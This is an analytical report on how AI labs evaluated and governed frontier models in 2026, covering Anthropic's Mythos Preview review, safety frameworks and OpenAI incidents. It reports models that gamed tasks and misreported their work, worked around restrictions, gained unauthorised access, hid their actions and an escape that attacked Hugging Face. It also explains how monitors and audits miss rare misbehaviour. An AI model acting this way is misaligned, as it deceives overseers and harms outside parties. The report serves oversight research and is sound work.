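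Even when the software works properly, the setup can affect the result as much as the model does. In one task, a model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. With the standard tools, Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster and Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster, but Opus 4.6 reached 427 times with an experimental set of tools. Time limits can also hide a gain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Mythos Preview scored 82% under the official limits. When Anthropic used corrected versions of the tasks and extended the limit to four hours, the score rose to 92.1%.

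A genuine score can also reflect a narrower ability than it appears to. In the Firefox test, almost all of Mythos Preview's successful attacks relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

### Deliberate underperformance

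A score can also be too low because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might do this to avoid the extra safeguards that would follow if it showed a dangerous ability.

Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities for signs of refusal, deliberate error or unhelpfulness. A researcher then read the 20 transcripts, or parts of transcripts, that scored above a low cut-off. Most involved refusals, conflicting instructions or opportunities to cheat. In four of them, Mythos Preview found a way to cheat but did not use it.

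In one case that looked like sandbagging, Mythos Preview found the hidden answers to a forecasting task and could have submitted a nearly perfect result. It submitted a worse one because a perfect score might look suspicious. That result was still far better than the task required, so the model was hiding its cheating more than its ability. Even so, Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in similar tests of earlier Claude models.

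A check like this depends mostly on the model writing down what it is doing. Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview's internal workings suggests that the model does not always do so. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, it appeared to consider, without writing this down, that it might be in a test. A clean transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, although this does not mean the model underperformed in those cases.

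Outside testers provide a partial check on errors in either direction. One group gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, which the model could not have seen in training. The model rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic, an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. The testers had little time, so the model might have done better with more. But the problem was well defined and its results were easy to verify, which suits AI better than most research does.

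### What caused the gain

Anthropic therefore had good reason to believe Mythos Preview's scores reflected a real improvement. The slope ratio had also shown that progress was accelerating, and the company had to work out whether its own AI models had caused this. If they had, each generation of models might speed up the development of the next.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They said the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. This is plausible, since those models were from an earlier, weaker generation. But researchers may be inclined to see a breakthrough as their own work, and Anthropic shared further details only with outside reviewers.

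The company says any AI contribution to the bend came from older models. That would rule out a contribution from Mythos Preview itself, but not from the models that helped to build it.

The company then asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI help at all. Answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. Anthropic concluded that overall progress had risen by much less, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. One simple way to express this relationship is:

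overall speed-up = (productivity gain)^e

The exponent e measures how strongly overall progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic did not publish its value, but it estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require about a 40-fold productivity gain, roughly ten times the fourfold gain staff reported. Under this formula, e would be about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace of progress, which is roughly the company's threshold. People may well overestimate their own productivity gains, which would make the real speed-up smaller. But the conclusion depends heavily on e, which outsiders cannot check.

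During the first weeks of internal use, employees claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller, or different in kind, than people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. These findings are useful evidence against the most dramatic stories. However, Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only positive claims, so it would have missed any contribution that nobody had noticed.

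### Could the model replace a researcher?

The threshold also covers a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company used to rule this out with automated research tasks, because a model that failed them clearly lacked the necessary skills. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, did too well on the tasks for Anthropic to rule this out that way, so the company had to rely more on what its employees thought.

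One of the 18 staff surveyed thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on the software around it. The weaknesses they reported included managing a vague task for a week, checking its own work, following instructions, and judging which ideas were worth pursuing.

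Eighteen answers are too few for a precise estimate. If Anthropic had chosen the 18 respondents at random from a large workforce, one positive answer would be compatible with a true share anywhere from almost zero to about 27%, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model. It may have been right, but it held no such discussions this time and was discounting the more alarming answers based on conversations about a different model.

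Anthropic gave more weight to the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had spoken to employees and observed how they used the model. The officer concluded that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic published several examples of the model's poor work to show why. In one, the user caught four factual errors while the model was writing a technical tutorial, and asking it to check its facts did not remove them all. In another, it gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that one quick test could have settled. In a third, it ran about 160 more experiments after finishing an optimisation task, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such result as a new best.

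No competent researcher would work like this, and Anthropic said several full-time employees had been trying to fix such faults for months. The examples are good evidence that Mythos Preview could not replace a senior researcher, but weaker evidence about whether it could greatly speed up the researchers who supervised it. Anthropic thought this would probably require either very broad abilities or extreme strength in some central area of AI research, and it expected staff to notice either one.

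In June 2026, Anthropic reported similar faults in its next-generation model, Claude Mythos 5. In one case the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not, and in another it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below the level of the company's engineers, and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this.

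### The 24-hour review

A strong model can do damage before anyone has worked out where its strength came from, so Anthropic had to decide on internal use while much of this evidence was still missing. During the 24-hour hold, it gave only a small group of testers access to the first usable version of Mythos Preview and kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, where a model can run commands and change files with little supervision.

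The alignment, interpretability and security specialists ran about a dozen quick sets of tests in parallel. In the automated behavioural audit, one AI model put Mythos Preview through simulated situations and another judged its behaviour. The testers repeated the audit after suppressing the model's internal signals associated with being tested, in case it was behaving well only because it recognised a test. They also replayed a week of employees' requests to coding agents, reviewed the model's recent behaviour in training, and checked whether it was underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

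Other tests measured what the model could do if it turned against the company. One measured how well it could evade safeguards. Another measured how much it could work out without writing anything down, which matters because monitoring relies partly on its written reasoning. Security staff also tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The testers found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It refused to take part in the thefts even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of obeying it. But Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without alerting a monitor, and could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps that it had not, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong.

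The testers recommended going ahead. Anthropic says research leadership reviewed that recommendation but does not name who made the final decision. It describes the exercise as a coarse check for the most serious risks. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, calls the new review an important detail that others had overlooked.

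### What the review missed

In a later retrospective, Anthropic found that the review had missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model under monitoring. When a restriction kept early versions from finishing a task, they sometimes worked around it, obtained access nobody had given them, or exposed internal information. In a few cases they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unacceptable means rather than pursuing a separate goal.

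Several features of the review made this behaviour hard to find. It tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, and the automated audit had trouble simulating very long sessions convincingly. Limiting access to a small group made the test safer, but that group used the model for fewer kinds of work than the whole company would. Testers had only 24 hours, so they concentrated on the most obvious failures.

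A simple comparison with the previous model would also have been misleading. On every test that measured a model's behaviour separately from its abilities, all the versions of Mythos Preview that staff used looked safer than Opus 4.6. The added risk came from what Mythos Preview could do and how much freedom employees gave it. A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still pose a greater risk, because its rare failures can do more harm.

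During training, Anthropic's automated review had flagged Mythos Preview for expanding its own access in about 0.2% of episodes. The company was concerned about related behaviour at the time, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a well-designed test can miss behaviour that is rare enough. If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is:

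1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behaviour occurs once in a million sessions, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of showing it. To reach a 95% chance, a lab would need about three million tests, or roughly 35 every second for a full day. Anthropic's full behavioural audit, which it runs separately from the 24-hour review, uses 2,300 sessions per model.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 2,300 tests | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
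|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 sessions | 90% | Over 99.9% | About 3,000 |
| Once in 10,000 sessions | 21% | 63% | About 30,000 |
| Once in a million sessions | 0.2% | 1% | About 3 million |

If a lab runs 10,000 tests and never sees the behaviour it is looking for, it can be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs in fewer than about one session in 3,300. If the company's employees and automated agents then run a million sessions, a rate just below that limit would mean about 300 incidents.

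Testers are much more likely to see the behaviour if they know which situations bring it out. Suppose it occurs once in a million ordinary sessions but once in a thousand when a restriction blocks the model's task. Then about 3,000 tests of blocked tasks would give a 95% chance of seeing it. Anthropic later moved its audit in this direction by connecting the model to real tools on isolated computers and starting some tests from actual sessions that had led to reckless behaviour. But a lab can target a situation only after someone has thought of it or it has caused trouble.

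More troublingly, a model might deliberately misbehave so rarely that testers would never see it. Anthropic tested whether models could do this by telling them to perform a harmless action 1% of the time and sampling 4,000 responses, in which a model that followed the instruction exactly would act about 40 times. With no help, Mythos Preview never acted. It acted twice when the researchers gave it a random code to use in deciding, and 18 times when they suggested a method for generating randomness. These results make a deliberate strategy of rare misbehaviour unlikely for Mythos Preview, but they don't rule out behaviour that is rare because the circumstances that provoke it are rare.

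### Monitoring after staff have access

A short review cannot cover such cases, so a lab also has to monitor the model while employees use it. Anthropic used software to examine past internal sessions. The software flagged attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. It found no clear cover-ups by the final version of the model.

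These figures count only what the software detected, so the true rates could be higher. Anthropic also warns that cover-ups might be more common in other kinds of work. Still, monitoring covers far more sessions than a day of testing can, and those sessions involve real tasks. Its main weakness is that the software reads each session afterwards, so it can reveal a harmful action but cannot prevent it. Anthropic had some separate controls that acted immediately, and one stopped an attempt by the model to gain extra permissions. After monitoring found that Mythos Preview had occasionally put confidential material on pages that outsiders could reach, the company added controls to prevent this.

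Anthropic considered the 24-hour review worthwhile despite its failures and said it would repeat the review for future models. It planned to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot, so that technical problems would not use up the review period, and to run more of the tests inside the tools that employees use.

Anthropic's monitoring found similar behaviour in later models. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, occasionally tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely tried to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together these attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. The company also reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely worked around its controls.

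Meanwhile, the written reasoning available to such monitoring has become harder to follow. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's written reasoning was somewhat denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models, and that it did not always include the model's thoughts about being tested or graded.

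## Thresholds set in advance and the people who decide

Once a lab has confirmed that a model is much stronger than expected, someone has to decide what to do about it, often with a launch date approaching and competitors close behind. Labs use safety frameworks to try to settle part of that decision before anyone has a particular model to defend. This is difficult because the company has to describe a dangerous ability before anyone has seen it.

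Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on the same idea, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

### The three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two relate to rapid AI progress. The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers models that a company relies on so heavily, and gives so much access, that they could sabotage its work, for instance by influencing how it trains their successors. Anthropic believes several of its models had reached this level before Mythos Preview. The threshold for automated research is reached roughly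 when AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can do AI research entirely on its own, or if OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to revise its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

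The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the earlier pace of research and OpenAI sets its Critical level at five times, while Google DeepMind gives no figure. Two companies whose research had sped up by the same amount could therefore report different results while following their own rules.

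| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff | Internal evaluators, then a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | Internal evaluators |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he appoints | Internal governance councils |
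| Who can overrule | The board of directors | The board of directors | No dedicated body |
| Internal use | Covered if Anthropic judges that a model adds significant risk | Covered for agents that substantially advance the frontier, and during development at the Critical level | Covered for large-scale use of models that reach a research threshold |

At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an independent body that helps choose the company's directors) normally hear about a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. Both must explicitly approve a decision in advance only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the risk. The Trust gained further powers in April 2026, including the power to request an outside review of a risk report.

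Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to show the full text of each risk report to at least 200 of them, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Until July 2026, it promised the full text to all staff with ordinary clearance. It said it made the change because the company had grown and some of the material was sensitive. These may be good reasons, but fewer people can now compare the public version with the full text.

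Outside review is still mostly optional. Anthropic must commission a full review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and is redacted so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusions. Those reviewers may publish anything except confidential information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review of the August report, was written under tighter terms. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but they had only the risk report to work from.

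### Testing intervals as a safety margin

A threshold is of little use if a model passes it between tests, so the early frameworks tied new tests to growth in effective compute. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first policy called for them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of improvements from later training, since those can make a model more capable with little extra compute.

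The time between tests depends on how fast effective compute grows:

months between tests = 12 × ln(step) ÷ ln(growth per year)

Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If the pace of progress doubles, two years of growth happen in one, and effective compute grows 225-fold (15 × 15) a year.

| Step that triggers new tests | Growth of 15-fold a year | Growth of 225-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
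| Twofold (OpenAI) | 3.1 months | 1.5 months |
| Fourfold (Anthropic) | 6.1 months | 3.1 months |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind) | 7.9 months | 4.0 months |

If the growth rate of effective compute doubles, a rule that schedules tests by compute keeps the amount of growth between tests constant but gives evaluators half as long to do the same work. A rule based on the calendar gives them the same time but allows more growth between tests. Over six months, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold at the slower rate and 15-fold at the faster one.

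Anthropic's first policy also included a sixfold buffer. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still more than a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger level. Because the company tested at every fourfold increase, a factor of 1.5 remained for analysing the results and adding safeguards. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it takes about 54 days to grow by that factor, and at 225-fold a year it takes about 27. METR's examination of Anthropic's data in 2026 took eleven weeks, which is longer than either period.

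Anthropic found the rules hard to follow even when progress was slower. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold figure and extended the three-month limit to six months, saying the shorter limit had led teams to test often at the expense of quality.

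The versions compared here no longer include any of the three compute steps. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those already analysed. Google DeepMind tests its models regularly and sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level. OpenAI combines frequent automated tests with deeper assessments where it sees a need.

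There was a case for dropping the numbers, because effective compute is a poor guide to gains from reinforcement learning and a sudden jump can occur within a single step of any size. But a fixed number is easy to check, so Anthropic had to admit that its three-day delay was a breach. By contrast, the company itself judges whether a model is "significantly more capable".

### Two years of progress in one

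Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if there is what it calls dramatic acceleration, meaning that AI abilities overall improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace.

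Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which computation triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, for growth of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The February 2026 version was ambiguous on this point, and Anthropic clarified it in April.

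The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second condition keeps an unusually slow period from serving as the baseline, which would make an ordinary recovery look like a dramatic acceleration.

Automated research or engineering must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A company can double its pace by hiring people or buying chips, but it needs still more of them to accelerate again. If AI caused the doubling, the better model it helped build can take over its work, and the pace may rise again without further hiring. Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of that process and admits that the threshold has been hard to define.

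In July 2026 Anthropic specified another case that would not meet the threshold. Suppose its capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and would now rise by only 6 without AI tools, but rises by 12 with them. AI has doubled the current pace, but the index is rising only 1.2 times as fast as before, so the threshold is not met. Anthropic argues that whatever is slowing the rest of its research could keep offsetting the help from AI. This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it works less well as a measure of how far a company depends on systems it may not fully understand, because AI accounts for half the progress in this example.

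In April the requirement about causes had kept Mythos Preview below the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling it observes or expects. Zinner's newsletter lists a bot as co-author, which is a reason for caution, but Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), which cites Gizmodo, describes the same change between the 2 November and 10 November versions of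 the filing.

People had disagreed for some time about how close Anthropic was to the threshold. Zinner says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not write its assessment, read the same findings and concluded in a comment, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that the threshold already seemed to have been crossed.

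Acting on expectations avoids waiting months for benchmark trends to show an acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score. Anthropic has not said publicly which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the filing.

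### The end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, crossing a threshold could in principle stop Anthropic's work. The company described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped this language.

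The new version separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but a tougher security standard, intended to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, became a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors did not match them. They say it now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

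Anthropic also replaced its two thresholds for AI research with one. The lower of the old thresholds applied once a model could do all the work of an entry-level, remote Anthropic researcher. The company would then have had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to an acceptable level. The new policy does not require this for such a model, although the threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers similar dangers.

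In exchange, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. It will report its progress on these goals, but they are not binding.

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. It said that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have had serious consequences for the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that some of the higher security standards were not currently achievable.

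The argument about incentives is stronger than it may first appear, because labs increasingly rely on judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a line, and people find it easier to be honest when the answer does not shut down their company. Anthropic's decision on 10 November is consistent with this, as it declared the threshold met nine days before the date Playtech gave for Anthropic's shares to begin trading.

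Williams and Freund's main objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A broken promise to pause would have attracted attention from the public and perhaps regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world. A report in which the company admits to a high risk and explains why it is going ahead will not have the same effect. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitment but not the new reports, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

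Some critics also felt misled, because Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, which is partly why they were fairly positive about the change. Their doubt is a reason to prefer honesty to an empty promise, but it does little to defend the earlier promise.

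Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

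It is unclear whether the first situation applies after the determination of 10 November. Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, which it is unlikely to have. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028, but the policy does not specify whether that counts as "soon". It is also unclear whether the rule on outside review covers any current model, because the rule applies to models that have crossed the threshold and Anthropic based its determination on models that do not yet exist. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

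At this threshold, the policy clearly calls for a set of company projects. They include ambitious security research, systematic tests of alignment, and comprehensive records of important AI development work, which AI systems would search for security threats and misconduct by people or models. Another is an internal method for finding ways around the safeguards that works better than the combined efforts of bug bounty participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed its goal in this area on 6 October, almost three months early, with a test of safeguards against biological weapons.

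In the month of the determination, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but said the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He proposed legal speed limits, which would also bind competitors, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

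In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company made clear in a footnote to the system card that this decision was not prompted by a threshold in its policy, which has none for cybersecurity. Under older versions of the policy, the company was only assessing whether to treat cyber operations as a formal risk, and the February rewrite removed that reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause the kind of catastrophe the policy addresses, which it defines as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

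Within six weeks of removing cyber operations from its policy, Anthropic withheld a model from general sale because of the risk from them. The policy does cover new chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic had concluded, with substantial uncertainty, that the danger from these would have stayed low even if it had released the model to everyone.

Anthropic had evidently reached its view of the cyber risk some time before the limited release of Mythos. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had already reported that the company was privately warning senior government officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Part of this account rests on unnamed sources, but the private warnings are easy to believe because Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities.

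The episode is evidence that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up revenue to be stricter than their rules require. It does little to show that the rules work, because they would not require the company to treat the next model with similar abilities the same way.

### The missing model in the February risk report

Anthropic published its first risk report on 24 February 2026. The new policy took effect that day, and employees got access to Mythos Preview. The policy required each report to cover all public models and any internal models that Anthropic determined could pose significant risks beyond those of the public models. The most capable model in the February report was Claude Opus 4.6.

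After the system card came out, some readers noticed the shared date and asked why Mythos Preview was missing. They could point to the 24-hour review as a sign that the company was already worried about the model. In April the company judged the risk from misalignment to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

The wording gives Anthropic a defence, because the duty began only when the company determined that an internal model posed significant additional risk, and it may not have determined this on the first day of use. It is also unclear whether the report or the model came first that day. Deliberate evasion is less likely because Anthropic could have removed all doubt by waiting one more day before giving staff access. The omission was still harmful, because it left readers with an outdated picture of the models in use at the company on the day the report came out.

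Critics also asked whether giving staff the model would have broken the previous policy. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective. Under the old policy, it would have had to defend that judgement again for a much stronger model or make the detailed safety case, but the new policy required neither. There is no public evidence that Anthropic timed the change to avoid these requirements. At least one goal in its new safety roadmap is dated 19 February, so part of the rewrite was ready before the review of Mythos Preview.

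Anthropic has since changed the rules. A risk report now covers models in use on a stated date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than those it has already analysed. Had it made that determination about Mythos Preview on 24 February, the analysis would have been due by 26 March. Anthropic published one on 7 April. But the 30 days still start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow decision delays the deadline.

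In practice, coverage has improved. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discusses an unreleased model that it calls Model 2 and has a section on reviewing models before internal use.

### Astra and the Critical level

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had set a cybersecurity threshold for its models. Its April 2025 framework classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

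In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, seven months after the GPT-5.3-Codex decision, it classified Astra as its first Critical model in a post called *Path to Astra*.

The classification affected both development and release. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development at this level until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. In August it suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. When it began releasing the model on 3 September, it gave only a small group of testers the full cyber abilities and made the general version refuse advanced cyber requests.

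The threshold therefore influenced how OpenAI handled and released the model, but delayed the release by only two days after the formal classification. OpenAI both writes the standard for Critical safeguards and decides whether its safeguards meet it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the standard is demanding or just convenient. Its willingness to use the Critical label, despite obvious commercial reasons to settle on High, is some evidence of good faith.

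One of the safeguards, having people and programs read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, may also be getting weaker. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which leaves less to check. OpenAI says it did not intend this and denies that the model's thinking has moved into a hidden layer.

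## How labs have slowed, paused or withheld models

OpenAI's precautions with Astra delayed parts of its work by several weeks. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for much longer. Anthropic wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

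Anthropic gave this account afterwards, and as a young company it may have had other reasons to wait. But by its own explanation, it stopped waiting because other models had caught up, not because it had solved a safety problem. Its 2026 policy follows the same reasoning, allowing some delays to end once the company no longer has a significant lead.

### What a "pause" can mean

Companies and journalists use "pause" for actions that stop very different amounts of work. Withholding a release keeps a model from customers, but the lab can keep using and improving it. Anthropic withheld Claude in 2022 and withheld Mythos Preview from most customers in 2026. Restricting internal use takes a model away from employees and their automated agents, as Anthropic did during its 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview, but researchers may still be training the next version.

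A lab can also stop one kind of training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning but did not say it had stopped pretraining. Someone who read only the headline could easily have thought the company had stopped building models.

To roll back training, a lab returns to an earlier snapshot of the model and discards everything the model has learned since. It loses the computation spent on that learning, and removes an unwanted behaviour only if the behaviour arose after the snapshot. Anthropic reportedly rolled back three days of Mythos Preview's training, but this is unverified. The company has acknowledged adjustments to training, which may or may not have included a rollback.

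Delaying pretraining is the earliest of these steps, because the model does not yet exist. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The statement was on the record, but the spokesperson was responding to a story about worried employees and had an obvious reason to mention examples of restraint. The published statement does not name the model or give the length of the delay.

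No lab in the 2026 cases below stopped all work on a model. That would have meant no further training, no internal use, no release and no reuse of the model in a successor.

### A long-running model that ignored its limits

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, that it had suspended internal access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions.

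In one case, OpenAI staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on had instructions for participants to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up when OpenAI's restrictions blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and later used it in record-breaking entries.

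OpenAI used the failures to write new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging each action separately, because the steps of a long task can each look acceptable but together produce something the user would have refused. Staff then replayed some of the earlier sessions with the new safeguards on. The monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity.

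OpenAI restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not say how long the suspension had lasted. The replay was a fairly easy test of the monitor because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying incidents of the same kind.

### The Hugging Face incident and the August pause

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on hacking skills broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also got into four other services, which OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

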